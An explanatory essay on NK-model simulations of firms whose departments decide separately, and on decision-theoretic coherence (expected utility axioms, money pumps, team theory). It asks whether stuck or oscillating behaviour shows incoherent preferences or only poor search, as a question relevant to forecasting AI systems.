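# Do stuck and oscillating organizations have incoherent preferences, or only poor solutions?

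## How firms search when departments decide separately

A firm can keep a poor set of choices for years, or keep switching between two sets. Either behaviour could mean that the firm has inconsistent goals, or that its goals are consistent but it fails to find the choices that would achieve them. Management researchers have studied this behaviour largely in simulated firms, where several departments each control some of the choices and nobody can examine every combination.

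The answer matters for forecasting how AI systems will behave because, according to one argument, highly capable systems will act as if each maximized a single consistent objective. Many AI systems now have several parts that make their own choices, as the departments of a firm do. When such a system behaves erratically, forecasters have to decide whether that is evidence against the argument or only a sign that the system searched poorly for a solution.

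### The NK model

Most of the firm simulations use the NK model, which Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger proposed in the late 1980s to describe how genes jointly determine an organism's fitness. In *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, Levinthal (1997) brought the model into the study of organizations, replacing genes with a firm's attributes. In *A note on how NK landscapes work*, Csaszar (2018) reports more than 70 management papers that use NK models.

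The firm in the model faces N yes-or-no choices, such as whether to raise the advertising budget or broaden the product line. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, a complete set of choices is a string of N digits, here called a configuration. Three choices give eight configurations, and twelve give 4,096.

Each choice contributes an amount to the firm's payoff that depends on that choice and on K others. In *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007) give the example of a well-trained sales force, which may be worth more to a firm with a broad product line. K ranges from 0, where each choice's contribution is independent of the other choices, to N − 1, where it depends on all of them. They also collected published maps of real firms' activities. These maps cover 18 to 48 activities, and an activity depends on about two to four others on average, so real firms seem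 to lie between the extremes, if the maps are anywhere near complete.

The modeller does not know what the contributions in any real firm would be, and so draws them at random, usually from the numbers between 0 and 1. Each choice needs a separate draw for every combination of its own value and the values of the K choices that affect it, which makes 2^(K+1) draws per choice. The payoff of a configuration d is the average of the contributions:

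P(d) = (1/N) × [C_1(d) + C_2(d) + … + C_N(d)]

Here C_i(d) is the contribution of choice i when the firm has configuration d. The landscape is the mapping from each configuration to its payoff. Researchers picture payoff as height and search as an attempt to climb.

Csaszar's example is a portable computer with a small or large screen, a weak or strong battery, and a slow or fast processor. The screen's contribution to the payoff also depends on the processor, the battery's on the screen, and the processor's on the battery. Each contribution depends on one other choice, so K = 1. Configuration 001 has a small screen, a weak battery and a fast processor, which contribute 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The payoff is their average, 0.5.

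The same computer with a slow processor, 000, has a payoff of 0.60, so a designer at 000 who tries the fast processor loses 0.10. Processor speed does not affect the battery's contribution, which stays at 0.8. The whole loss comes from the screen and the processor, whose combined contribution drops from 1.0 to 0.7. The other two single changes also lower the payoff. Yet the best computer is 111, at 0.63, which differs from 000 in every component.

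A configuration like 000 is a local peak because changing any single choice lowers the firm's payoff, though changing several at once might raise it. The starting point of a search can therefore affect where it ends. A designer who accepts only single changes that raise the payoff ends at 000 when starting from 100, but can reach 111 when starting from 101.

Csaszar chose his numbers arbitrarily, and a more regular set makes the cause easier to see. In one such set, three choices form a ring, and each contributes 0.9 if it and the next choice are both 1, 0.6 if both are 0, and 0.2 if they differ.

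| Configuration | Contributions | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 three times | 0.60 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 0.6 once, 0.2 twice | 0.33 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 0.9 once, 0.2 twice | 0.43 |
| 111 | 0.9 three times | 0.90 |

A firm at 000 does worse if it changes one or two of its three choices, and better only if it changes all three. Each choice has a better value, but switching to it hurts the firm unless the other two change as well.

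If the choices are instead independent, and each contributes 0.6 at 0 and 0.9 at 1, every switch from 0 to 1 adds 0.1 to the payoff. A firm that makes one improvement at a time then reaches 111 from any start. More generally, such a firm reaches the best combination whenever K = 0. Chen and Tang (2025) explain in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* that one can then maximize each contribution separately, which leaves a single peak.

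At the other extreme, K = N − 1, changing one choice redraws every contribution, so the payoffs of different configurations are statistically independent. A configuration is a local peak if its payoff is higher than those of its N neighbours, which each differ from it in one choice. Because the payoffs are independent, the chance of this is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N configurations, so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1), the formula in *Local Optima Networks* (2014). That comes to two peaks for three choices and about 315 for twelve.

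### A firm with two departments

The simplest search has a single searcher. *Dealing with Complexity*, by Baumann and Siggelkow, models a design team that starts from a random configuration, tries changing one choice at a time, and keeps a change if it raises the payoff. The team stops when no single change helps. If it looks at the whole system from the start, it can stop only at a local peak.

Firms rarely work like this. No manager can assess everything, so firms divide choices among different people. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006), in *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions*, point out that if the choices were independent, a firm could give each one to a separate manager with full autonomy and lose nothing. When choices are interdependent, however, one manager's decision changes the value of another's. Their example is the broker Schwab, which put its established brand on its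 early online service. The brand let Schwab charge more than unknown online rivals, and charging the lowest price on the market might have damaged the brand offline. A pricing manager and a brand manager who ignored each other could easily have undermined both decisions.

Rivkin and Siggelkow had already simulated a firm to study this problem in their 2003 article *Balancing Search and Stability*. The firm has a CEO and two departments, A and B, whose heads each control a separate share of the N choices. Three features of the firm matter for the question of coherence.

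**How many alternatives a manager can assess.** A department manager with three yes-or-no choices has seven alternatives to the present arrangement (2^3 − 1). A capable manager may assess all seven before proposing a change, while a less capable or busier one may assess only one or two. Neither considers combinations that would also require the other department to change.

Each department head is rewarded according to an incentive weight w between 0 and 1. Let C_A be the sum of the contributions from department A's choices and C_B the sum from department B's. The head of A ranks configurations by C_A + w × C_B, and the head of B by C_B + w × C_A. At w = 0, each head considers only their own department's contributions, even though their choices also affect the other's. At w = 1, both heads rank configurations by the same total, which is N times the firm's payoff P, so they agree on which of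 any two is better.

**What the CEO does with proposals.** An active CEO rejects changes that lower the firm's payoff. A rubber-stamping CEO approves whatever each department prefers.

The search then proceeds in periods. Each department head assesses some alternatives for their own department, assuming the other department won't change. Each head proposes the highest-ranked alternative to the CEO, or the present arrangement if no alternative beats it. If the CEO rubber-stamps the proposals, both take effect together, and the next period starts from the result.

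Each department head assumes that the other department will stay put. Even a head with w = 1 assumes this, so the assumption is not a sign of selfishness. It is reasonable when the other department seldom moves. But if both departments change in the same period, the firm ends up with a configuration that neither head has assessed, and its payoff may be lower than either head expected.

### Stuck, oscillating and mismatched firms

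A firm is **stuck** when it stays at a configuration even though another available one has a higher payoff. Baumann and Siggelkow use the 2003 article's term "sticking point" for a configuration at which search ends. In a firm with departments, a sticking point is a configuration the firm will not leave, given who may propose changes and who must approve them.

Sticking points and local peaks can differ because a local peak depends only on the landscape, while a sticking point also depends on the organization. Suppose one manager controls all three choices in the table above and can assess all seven alternatives. That manager moves from 000 to 111 in one step, so 000 is a local peak but not a sticking point. A firm can also be stuck at a configuration that is not a local peak. When w = 0, a single change may raise the firm's payoff but lower the contribution of the department that would have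 to make it. The head of that department has no reason to propose the change and the other head has no right to, so the firm stays where it is.

A stuck firm can look orderly from the inside. On a local peak, each choice makes sense given the others, which is why Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006) describe the danger as an "internally consistent but not-very-effective" set of decisions.

A firm is **oscillating** when it keeps returning to configurations it has already left, although the landscape has not changed. Baumann and Siggelkow use the phrase "problem-solving oscillations" to describe how designers go back and forth between local adaptations because each adjusts one part without regard to the others.

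Suppose a firm does well with a broad product line and a well-trained sales force, nearly as well with a narrow line and a lightly trained sales force, and badly with the other two combinations. It currently has a narrow line and a well-trained sales force. The head of products sees the trained staff and proposes broadening the line. In the same period, the head of sales sees the narrow line and proposes cutting the training. If the CEO approves both changes, the firm ends up with a broad line that its staff cannot sell. In the next period, the head of products narrows the line and the head of sales restores the training, which returns the firm to where it began. Each head was right about the effect of one change with everything else held fixed, and both may have been judging by the payoff of the whole firm.

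**Mismatched** covers two conditions that are easy to run together.

A firm's choices may not fit each other, as with a broad product line and untrained staff. A working test is whether the firm could raise its payoff by changing one choice and leaving the rest alone. Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003) hold in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer* that a firm's activities must be consistent with one another and also suit its current environment. Activities can be consistent without suiting the environment, as they are at a low local peak.

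In the other condition, the departments pursue different ends. With w below 1, the heads of A and B may rank the same two configurations in opposite orders, yet the choices the firm has made may still fit together well. Conversely, the sales and product heads above may share a single end and still make choices that clash, so an outsider who sees only clashing choices cannot infer that the managers' rankings conflict.

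The labels can also overlap. A firm may be stuck with choices that do not fit together, for example when the only department that could fix the problem would be worse off if it did.

### Where the firm's payoff comes from

All of these descriptions depend on P. Calling a simulated firm stuck means that some other configuration has a higher P, which the researcher can check because they generated the landscape. The researcher specifies P before the simulation starts, and it does not depend on how the firm behaves.

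In a firm with w = 0, head A looks at A's contributions, head B looks at B's, and the CEO rubber-stamps what they send. Nobody in the firm compares configurations by P. The researcher can still compute P in every period and report that the firm performs poorly, but no decision in the firm depends on it. When w = 1, both heads do rank configurations by P, because the modeller has given them that ranking.

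The NK model therefore cannot show that a real firm has a single objective. It can show what follows if a firm has one and pursues it through a certain kind of search, or what happens to a chosen score when the departments care about something else. The standard model gives each configuration only one score, but a real firm's owners may care about profit, growth and survival without ever having settled how much of one they would give up for another. An observer who says that a real firm is stuck has chosen a measure of success, perhaps from the accounts or the stated strategy, and would need separate evidence that the firm's own decisions follow it.

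## What makes choices incoherent rather than merely poor

Choices are incoherent when no single ranking of the outcomes could fit them all. Judging choices incoherent, unlike judging them poor, requires no outside measure of success such as P. The usual standard comes from expected utility theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived from a few axioms in 1944.

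### The axioms and the theorem

The axioms concern an agent's preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. If X, Y and Z are lotteries, the axioms are:

- Completeness: the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then the agent finds X at least as good as Z.
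- Independence: an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. The same goes for any other odds that leave X and Y some chance.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function represents them. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, and it represents the agent's preferences if the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

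EU(L) = p_1 × u(o_1) + p_2 × u(o_2) + … + p_n × u(o_n)

Here p_i is the probability of outcome o_i. The utility scale is arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no preference.

The distances between utilities matter, not only their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and staying dry without it 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 4. If the three utilities are 2, 4 and 8 instead, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

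A standard NK firm doesn't choose between lotteries. Each configuration has one certain payoff, and a manager who assesses a configuration learns what it is. If a firm accepts whatever raises P, squaring every payoff would leave all its decisions unchanged, because only the order of the payoffs matters. A department head who had to guess the other department's next move would face a lottery, but the usual model has each head assume that the other will not change anything. NK simulations are therefore relevant to completeness and transitivity, but hardly at all to independence.

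When payoffs are certain and the number of configurations is finite, a complete and transitive ranking is also enough to guarantee that a firm has a utility function. Let u(x) be the number of configurations that the firm finds no better than x, including x itself. If the firm prefers x to y, then by transitivity every configuration counted in u(y) is also counted in u(x). Since u(x) also counts x, which u(y) does not, u(x) is larger than u(y).

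An agent only has to be representable in this way to be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from several philosophers that an agent who can be represented as maximizing expected utility need not really have those utilities. The same agent can also be represented as failing to maximize expected utility, if we attribute odd enough beliefs to it. So a firm could be coherent even if its members never calculate a utility or agree on a goal.

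### A money pump

The best-known argument that an agent's preferences should satisfy the axioms is that an agent who violates them can end up paying for nothing. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) starts with an academic who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it has more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers the full professorship to the associate one.

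The dean charges her $20 for each swap. She pays to exchange the full professorship for the assistant one, pays again to exchange that for the associate one, and pays a third time to get the full professorship back. She now has the offer she started with and $60 less, and her preferences give her a reason to repeat the same swaps.

No utility function represents these preferences, because it would need u(full) > u(associate) > u(assistant) > u(full), and no number is greater than itself. She has also followed a dominated strategy, meaning a plan that, by her own preferences, is worse than another available plan in some respect and better in none. Keeping the first offer would have given her the same job and $60 more.

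An academic who knew all the offers in advance could avoid this version. She would see that she would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave her with the full professorship and $60 less. She prefers the assistant professorship to that, so she would stop after the first swap.

Gustafsson replies with a different sequence of offers. The dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship for $20 and close the matter. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post for free, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. If she refuses everything, she keeps the full professorship for free. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take the assistant post over the full professorship, so the second offer is in effect a choice between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. The first offer is then a choice between associate and the full professorship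 less $20. As long as $20 is too little to change her preference for the full professorship, she pays, this time because she looks ahead.

Some philosophers still think cyclic preferences can be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and receives $10,000 for each step up. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he prefers every setting to the one below it. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in agony, and he would rather be back at 0. His preferences may be reasonable at each step, but they form a cycle that no utility function over the settings can fit, so they are incoherent whether or not they are reasonable.

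### Why a bad result does not prove bad preferences

A money pump supports the claim that incoherent preferences can lead an agent to make dominated choices. But dominated choices do not prove that an agent's preferences are incoherent, because agents with fully coherent preferences make them too.

The product and sales heads who kept undoing each other's work both wanted a higher payoff for the whole firm, but each was wrong about what the other was about to do. If one of them had made no changes for a single period, the firm would have reached a good configuration and could have stayed there. Their plan was dominated according to the ranking they shared.

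Limited search has the same effect. In the firm whose three choices form a ring, a manager who tests one change at a time may never get from 000 to 111, but would rank 111 higher if someone pointed it out. More search would help this manager, but different preferences would not.

When options are limited, whether staying at 000 is a dominated choice depends on whose options one counts. A department head who controls only one of the three choices can't bring about 111. The head can only stay at 000 or move to a worse configuration, so staying is not a dominated choice for the head. It is for the firm as a whole, if the firm could have changed all three choices together.

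Gustafsson guards against this mistake in his arguments by requiring that the agent know the whole decision problem beforehand, since losing to someone who knows more is not necessarily a sign of irrationality. Managers in simulated firms almost never meet that condition, because they have looked at only a few of the configurations and do not know what the other department will propose.

The absence of losses also proves little, because an academic with cyclic preferences keeps her money if she never meets such a dean. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) adds that being open to exploitation does not by itself change an agent's preferences, even if there is some pressure to change them.

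### Do incoherent preferences always lead to dominated choices?

Writers on AI have often presented it as a theorem that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects four axioms with a utility function and does not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do end in a sure loss, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

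That leaves the money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how the agent will choose. Thornley mainly challenges the pump for completeness. Suppose a firm's owners have never settled how to trade profit against growth. Plan X scores 10 for profit and 2 for growth, plan Y scores 6 for each, and the owners prefer neither plan to the other.

The owners might be indifferent between X and Y, or their preferences might have a gap. A small change to one plan can show which. Let X− be plan X with profit cut to 9. If the owners are indifferent between X and Y, they will prefer Y to X−. If there is a gap, they may still have no preference between Y and X−, even though they prefer X to X−. Preferences with gaps like this are called incomplete.

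Such owners could swap X for Y and later swap Y for X−. Neither swap goes against a preference, but they finish with X− when they could have kept X. Gustafsson thinks there is a compelling money pump for completeness. Thornley answers that the owners can protect themselves with a simple rule of never choosing an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up X, they would refuse X− and keep Y. They never preferred X− to Y, so refusing it doesn't go against their preferences. He also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against a preference, provided that strict preferences are transitive and that the agent knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them.

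The academic could not use a similar rule to avoid her loss without turning down something she prefers, because she wants each of the swaps that lead to it.

One reply from Thornley's critics is that he has found only a missing condition, and that the complete class theorem supports the claim once the condition "if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive" is added. That fixes the error, but an argument meant to show that capable agents will have complete preferences can't begin by assuming that they do.

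A better reply is that owners who give up X for Y and then refuse X−, a slightly worse version of X, act as if they ranked Y above X−. Each further choice fills another gap in this apparent ranking, and after enough choices their behaviour may fit a utility function. But which function it fits depends on the order of the offers. If they had started with Y and swapped it for X, they would have followed the same rule and refused a slightly worse version of Y.

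Other critics point out that real agents do not know their future offers, so an agent with gaps in its preferences may have to fill those gaps in advance or risk a dominated result. Thornley responds that agents with complete preferences also regret some choices once they learn more. This part of the argument looks unsettled.

The deepest disagreement is about whether past options should affect a choice. Gustafsson holds that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach, so owners choosing between Y and X− should ignore the fact that they once had X. Under Thornley's rule, they should take it into account. Anyone who accepts Gustafsson's principle must reject that rule and lose the easy way to avoid the money pump. The simulated department heads could not use the rule, because they compare alternatives with the present arrangement and keep no record of what they have rejected.

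Gaps in preferences are a milder fault than cycles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require completeness, and most decision theorists ask only that an agent could complete the preferences without breaking the other requirements. The owners could do this in more than one way. If they gave profit a weight of 0.9 and growth 0.1, plans X, X− and Y would score 9.2, 8.3 and 6. With the weights reversed, the scores would be 2.8, 2.7 and 6. Both sets of weights rank X above X−, but the first puts Y last and the second puts it first, and the owners have no preference between Y and either of the other plans. The academic cannot complete her preferences in this way, because any ranking of the three jobs must reverse at least one preference she already has.

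### Which utility functions count

Whether behaviour is coherent depends on which utility functions one considers. Behaviour is suboptimal relative to a given utility function if another available option has a higher value under that function. It is incoherent relative to a class of utility functions if it is suboptimal relative to every function in the class.

At one extreme, the class contains only P. Any failure to maximize P then counts as incoherence, so a firm that has overlooked a good configuration is called incoherent, just like a firm with cyclic preferences. This makes "incoherent" and "poor" synonyms and settles the question by definition.

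At the other extreme, the class contains every function over whole histories, which are complete records of what happened and what the agent did. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that any behaviour then maximizes some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the action the agent actually takes at each point in a history and 0 to every other action, so no other course of action can score higher. The academic who pays $60 to go in a circle is coherent by this standard, since we can suppose she wanted to pay the dean and go in a circle.

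Shah used the argument to deny that behaviour must be goal-directed if it can be represented as maximizing something, since even a robot that merely twitches can be represented that way. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his reasoning as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between representability and goal-directed behaviour. The lesson for firms is narrower, namely that if all behaviour can be represented as maximizing something, we cannot use that fact to distinguish one kind of behaviour from another.

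Between these extremes are the functions that assign a value to each configuration, regardless of how the firm reached it. Three configurations form three pairs, so an agent with a strict preference in each pair can have any of 2^3 = 8 patterns of preference. Six of these are rankings and two are cycles. All eight match some function over histories, the six rankings match some function over configurations, and only one pattern matches P (if no two payoffs are equal). Functions over configurations rule out a larger share of patterns as the number of configurations grows. A firm with three binary choices has eight configurations and 28 pairs, which allow about 268 million patterns. Only 40,320 of them, or roughly one in 6,700, are rankings.

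This class also suits how modellers build the firms, because P and the department heads' own scores depend only on the configuration. If no function over configurations fits the firm's moves, then no motive the modeller gave any one member can explain all of those moves.

The test is easy to apply to a single run if each move counts as a preference for the new configuration over the old one. We can number the configurations in the order the firm visits them and use the numbers as utilities, as long as the firm never returns to a configuration it has left. If it does return, that configuration would need a utility higher than its own. So a stuck firm always passes, however low its payoff, and an oscillating firm always fails. But passing in one run is weak evidence of coherence, since a firm that approves changes only by unanimous vote, for example, may get stuck in different places from different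 starts.

One objection is that choosing this class is itself an assumption, which no theorem justifies. A shop that replaces its coats with swimwear every spring and brings the coats back every autumn keeps returning to configurations it has left, but this isn't incoherent, because coats in July and coats in December are different outcomes. A firm might also value novelty or care about the cost of switching, and then how it reaches an outcome matters to it as well as the outcome itself.

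Gustafsson faces the same difficulty with his money pumps, because any violation of the axioms disappears if one divides outcomes finely enough. He proposes to treat two outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them. Someone must still judge which differences it is rational to care about. In a simulation, the modeller knows the answer because he or she decided what the payoffs depend on. For a real firm, a finer description of the outcomes needs evidence other than the behaviour it would excuse. Without that evidence, Shah's construction applies again.

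### Whose preferences?

It also matters what "the firm's preferences" means. The phrase could refer to the payoff that the designer or researcher wrote down, the dispositions of the decision procedure (what the firm would do from each possible configuration), or the aims of the people in the firm.

Whether the firm with the product line and the sales force has incoherent preferences depends on what we count as its preferences. In the notation for its configurations, the first digit is 1 if the product line is broad, and the second is 1 if the sales force is well trained. The firm starts at 01, moves to 10, and goes back to 01. P assigns a number to each configuration, so as a set of preferences it is complete and transitive, and the firm's behaviour is suboptimal relative to it. The two heads both rank configurations by P, so their aims are coherent and identical. But if we infer the firm's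 preferences from its decision procedure, they are incoherent, because no function over configurations fits both moves.

These moves may not express preferences at all, since neither head ever compared 01 with 10 or meant the firm to go from one to the other. But the firm can decide things only through this procedure, which reliably moves it from either configuration to the other. Customers and competitors deal with the procedure and never see the managers' ranking. Both readings are defensible, so a report that a firm has cyclic preferences is incomplete unless it specifies who or what has them.

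AI Impacts gives an example with no stated payoff, in which a company goes through three CEOs who evaluate everything differently. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it tries to cut everything outside its central business. Each CEO may have a coherent ranking of the options, but the company's policies reverse one another. No one can say whether the company is also suboptimal without first choosing a measure, although all three CEOs would probably regret the money spent on moving into textiles and out again.

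Anyone judging whether choices are incoherent must therefore specify whose preferences are being judged and which class of utility functions is allowed. Three verdicts are then possible, and the first can be true alongside either of the others.

| Verdict | Which utility functions fit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal | The stated function ranks another available option higher | A firm that stays at 000 for 0.60 when 111 gives 0.90 |
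| Incomplete | No single function reproduces the gaps, but several together can | Owners with no preference between X and Y, or between X− and Y |
| Cyclic | None, alone or together | The academic who pays $60 to get her first offer back |

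## Stuck and oscillating firms whose departments share one objective

Departments that agree completely about what is good for the firm can still leave it stuck or keep it oscillating. Both can happen when just two departments, A and B, each choose whether to run a customer help line. If neither does, customers get no support. If both do, customers call the wrong line and hear conflicting answers. A single line works well, and B would run it slightly better than A.

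| Configuration | Help lines | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | none | 0.4 |
| 01 | B only | 0.8 |
| 10 | A only | 0.7 |
| 11 | both | 0.3 |

Both heads judge by the firm's payoff. Both rank the configurations 01, 10, 00, 11 from best to worst, and neither head's ranking ever changes.

### Taking turns

Suppose the firm starts at 00 and the head of A decides first. Opening a line raises the payoff from 0.4 to 0.7, so A opens one. A second line would lower the payoff to 0.3, so the head of B doesn't open one. A has no reason to close its line either, so the firm stays at 10. If B had decided first, the firm would have stopped at 01 and earned 0.8.

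Getting from 10 to 01 takes two changes at once, and each head can make only one. A can close its line, which gives 0.4, and B can open another, which gives 0.3. So 10 is both a local peak and a sticking point. The firm is suboptimal there, but its one move raised the payoff, so its behaviour fits the heads' shared utility function.

A head of A who looked further ahead might close the line anyway, expecting B to open one. The firm would lose 0.3 for one period and gain 0.1 in each later period, so it would break even after three periods at 01. But the heads in these models only compare the present configuration with the next one.

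The firm had to stop eventually because its departments took turns and each moved only if the move raised the firm's payoff. The payoff therefore rises with every change, and the firm can never return to a configuration it has left. With 2^N configurations, it can make at most 2^N − 1 changes, which is three for the help lines and 63 for a firm with six choices. Game theorists call a quantity that rises with every such move a potential, and here the potential is the firm's payoff.

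This argument requires that the landscape stay fixed, that the heads correctly predict the effects of their own changes, and that they make only changes that raise the payoff. A head who also made changes that left the payoff the same could alternate forever between two equally good configurations. The heads must also share one score, because if each had their own, a move that raised one head's score could lower another's.

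### The best for each member and the best for the team

Economists call a group like this a team, meaning that its members share one payoff but may act on different information. Radner and Marschak studied teams in *Team Decision Problems* (1955). A member's policy is a rule for what to do given what that member knows. In the help-line firm nothing is uncertain, so a policy is a choice of 0 or 1.

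In team theory, a set of policies is person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the team's expected payoff by changing only their own policy. It is team-optimal if no other set of policies gives a higher expected payoff. Every team-optimal set is also person-by-person optimal, but the reverse is false. In the help-line firm, 01 and 10 are both person-by-person optimal, but only 01 is team-optimal.

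Radner found that, some technicalities aside, the two standards coincide when the payoff is a concave and differentiable function of all the members' actions together. Concave means that partway between any two sets of actions, the payoff is at least as high as the straight line between their payoffs. Differentiable means that the payoff surface has no creases or jumps.

This works because, at a point where no member can improve alone, a smooth surface has zero slope in each member's direction. The slope in any combined direction is a sum of those slopes, so it is zero too. A concave surface that is flat in every direction at some point has its highest value there.

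Suppose, for example, two heads, A and B, choose budgets a and b, and the payoff is a + b − a² − b² + ab. The best a for a given b is (1 + b)/2, and the same formula gives the best b for a given a. If both budgets start at 0 and the heads take turns, A chooses 0.5, B chooses 0.75, A chooses 0.875, and both budgets approach 1, which is the best joint choice. Now suppose the payoff is the smaller of the two budgets. This function is concave but not smooth where the budgets are equal. If both budgets are 0.3, neither head gains by raising one alone, although both would gain by raising them together.

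Yes-or-no choices don't meet Radner's condition because there are no options between 0 and 1. Allowing lotteries doesn't fix this, because the expected payoff isn't concave in the probabilities. If each head opens a line with probability one half, independently of the other, the four configurations are equally likely and the expected payoff is 0.55. These probabilities are halfway between 01 and 10, whose payoffs average 0.75, so a concave payoff would be at least 0.75 there.

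The condition also fails in many problems that look smoother than this one. Yüksel and Saldi, who study the control of systems with several decision-makers, point out that convexity is natural when one fully informed person decides but does not generally extend to teams. They minimize a cost, so their convex cost corresponds to a concave payoff. A team can therefore fall well short of its best possible result even when each member has done the best they can individually, and this shortfall is not evidence that the members want different things.

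### Moving at the same time

Now let both heads decide in the same period, each expecting the other to change nothing, under a rubber-stamping CEO.

| Present configuration | A expects | B expects | The firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10, worth 0.7 | 01, worth 0.8 | 11, worth 0.3 |
| 11 | 01, worth 0.8 | 10, worth 0.7 | 00, worth 0.4 |

Both department heads open a line when the firm is at 00, and both close their lines when it is at 11. The firm therefore alternates between the two states forever and earns 0.35 on average, half of what it would earn at the worse of its two local peaks. If it had started at either peak, it would have stayed there, because neither head would have wanted to move.

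This pattern is more general than the example. Suppose two heads share a ranking without ties, and each can assess every alternative open to their own department. Each head's next choice then depends only on the other's present choice. A's choice in the first period therefore starts a chain in which B responds in the second period, A responds to that in the third, and so on. The heads would make the same choices if they took turns, so by the earlier argument the chain must settle on a pair of choices that neither head can improve alone. The same is true of the chain that begins with B's first choice.

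If both chains settle on the same pair, the firm stops there. If they settle on different pairs, the firm eventually alternates between two mixtures. One has A's half of the first pair and B's half of the second, and the other has the reverse. For the help lines, the two pairs are 01 and 10, and the mixtures are 00 and 11. So two such departments can't cycle through more than two configurations.

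Small changes to the procedure end the alternation without changing anyone's aims. Suppose each department head tosses a coin every period and acts only if it lands heads. Whenever the firm is at 00 or 11, there is an even chance that exactly one department moves, which takes the firm to a peak, where it stops. Reaching a peak takes two periods on average. Alternatively, one department head could announce a decision before the other decides, which amounts to taking turns.

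What the departments tell each other matters. In *Conformity*, Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall (2025) simulated organizations such as retail chains, whose units face very similar tasks and may copy what they learn from their peers. With some communication networks, giving the units more autonomy improved both the organization's performance and the similarity of its units. But when the units were interdependent, central control could still be better for keeping them alike. Copying would not help the help-line firm, because 00 and 11 are the configurations in which the two departments do the same thing. Each department head needs to know what the other is about to do, which can't be learned from a record of what worked for the other.

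Whether learning from experience helps depends on how the department heads learn. At 00, A should wait if it thinks the chance that B will move is above 3/8, while B should wait only if it thinks the chance that A will move is above 1/2. If both start out expecting no movement and raise their estimates slowly as they watch each other, A is the first to wait at 00. B then opens its line alone, and the firm reaches 01. If instead each head expects the other to repeat last period's action, both wait after a period of movement and both move after a period of waiting, so the firm still oscillates, but half as fast.

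### The simulated firms

Rivkin and Siggelkow (2003), in *Balancing Search and Stability*, varied the incentives, the ability of the department heads, the CEO's role and the pattern of interdependence in the same set of simulations. We can't separate poor coordination from conflicting aims in runs where each head considers only their own department. In those runs, there may be no configuration that both heads want to keep, so the firm could keep changing configuration even if the departments took turns.

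Firm-wide incentives remove the conflict between departments. According to the article, an active CEO's oversight is not always less valuable in such a firm, even though able managers who all want what is best for the firm seem to need little supervision.

The help-line firm suggests why a greater ability to assess alternatives can make the problem worse, and a numerical example shows how. Suppose a firm has six choices, three in each department, and every choice affects all the others (N = 6, K = 5), so the payoffs of different configurations are independent. Its current configuration is better than 90% of the rest, its department heads share one ranking, and the CEO approves every proposal. A head who assesses one randomly chosen alternative finds an improvement 10% of the time, so both heads find one in the same period only 1% of the time. A head who assesses seven finds an improvement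 about 52% of the time, and both do so about 27% of the time. When both move, the firm ends up at a configuration neither head assessed. Because its payoff is independent of those they did assess, it is roughly as good as a random draw, or about 0.65 of the best on a landscape of this size.

A configuration is a sticking point for two such heads if it beats the seven alternatives open to A and the seven open to B, which has a probability of 1/15. A landscape of 64 configurations therefore has about four sticking points on average, so the firm has places to stop. Having several is part of the problem, because A's choices may lead toward one sticking point while B's lead toward another.

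K = 5 is the maximum interdependence for six choices, and the effect should be weaker where fewer choices affect each other across departments. If neither department's choices affected the other's contributions, two heads with a shared aim could never spoil each other's moves, however many alternatives they assessed.

An active CEO can stop this wandering. If the CEO rejects every package of changes that lowers the payoff, the payoff can only go up, and the firm must stop for the same reason as when departments take turns. But it can stop in a worse place. In the help-line firm at 00, both heads propose to open a line. Together these changes would lower the payoff from 0.4 to 0.3, so a CEO who has to accept or reject the whole package turns it down. The heads make the same proposals next period, and the firm stays at 00 for good, although opening either line alone would nearly double its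 payoff. A CEO who could approve the proposals separately would choose only B's and get 0.8. *Balancing Search and Stability* also reports conditions in which a hierarchy leads to poorer long-term performance, and attributes this to a general tension between searching widely and settling on good choices once the firm has found them.

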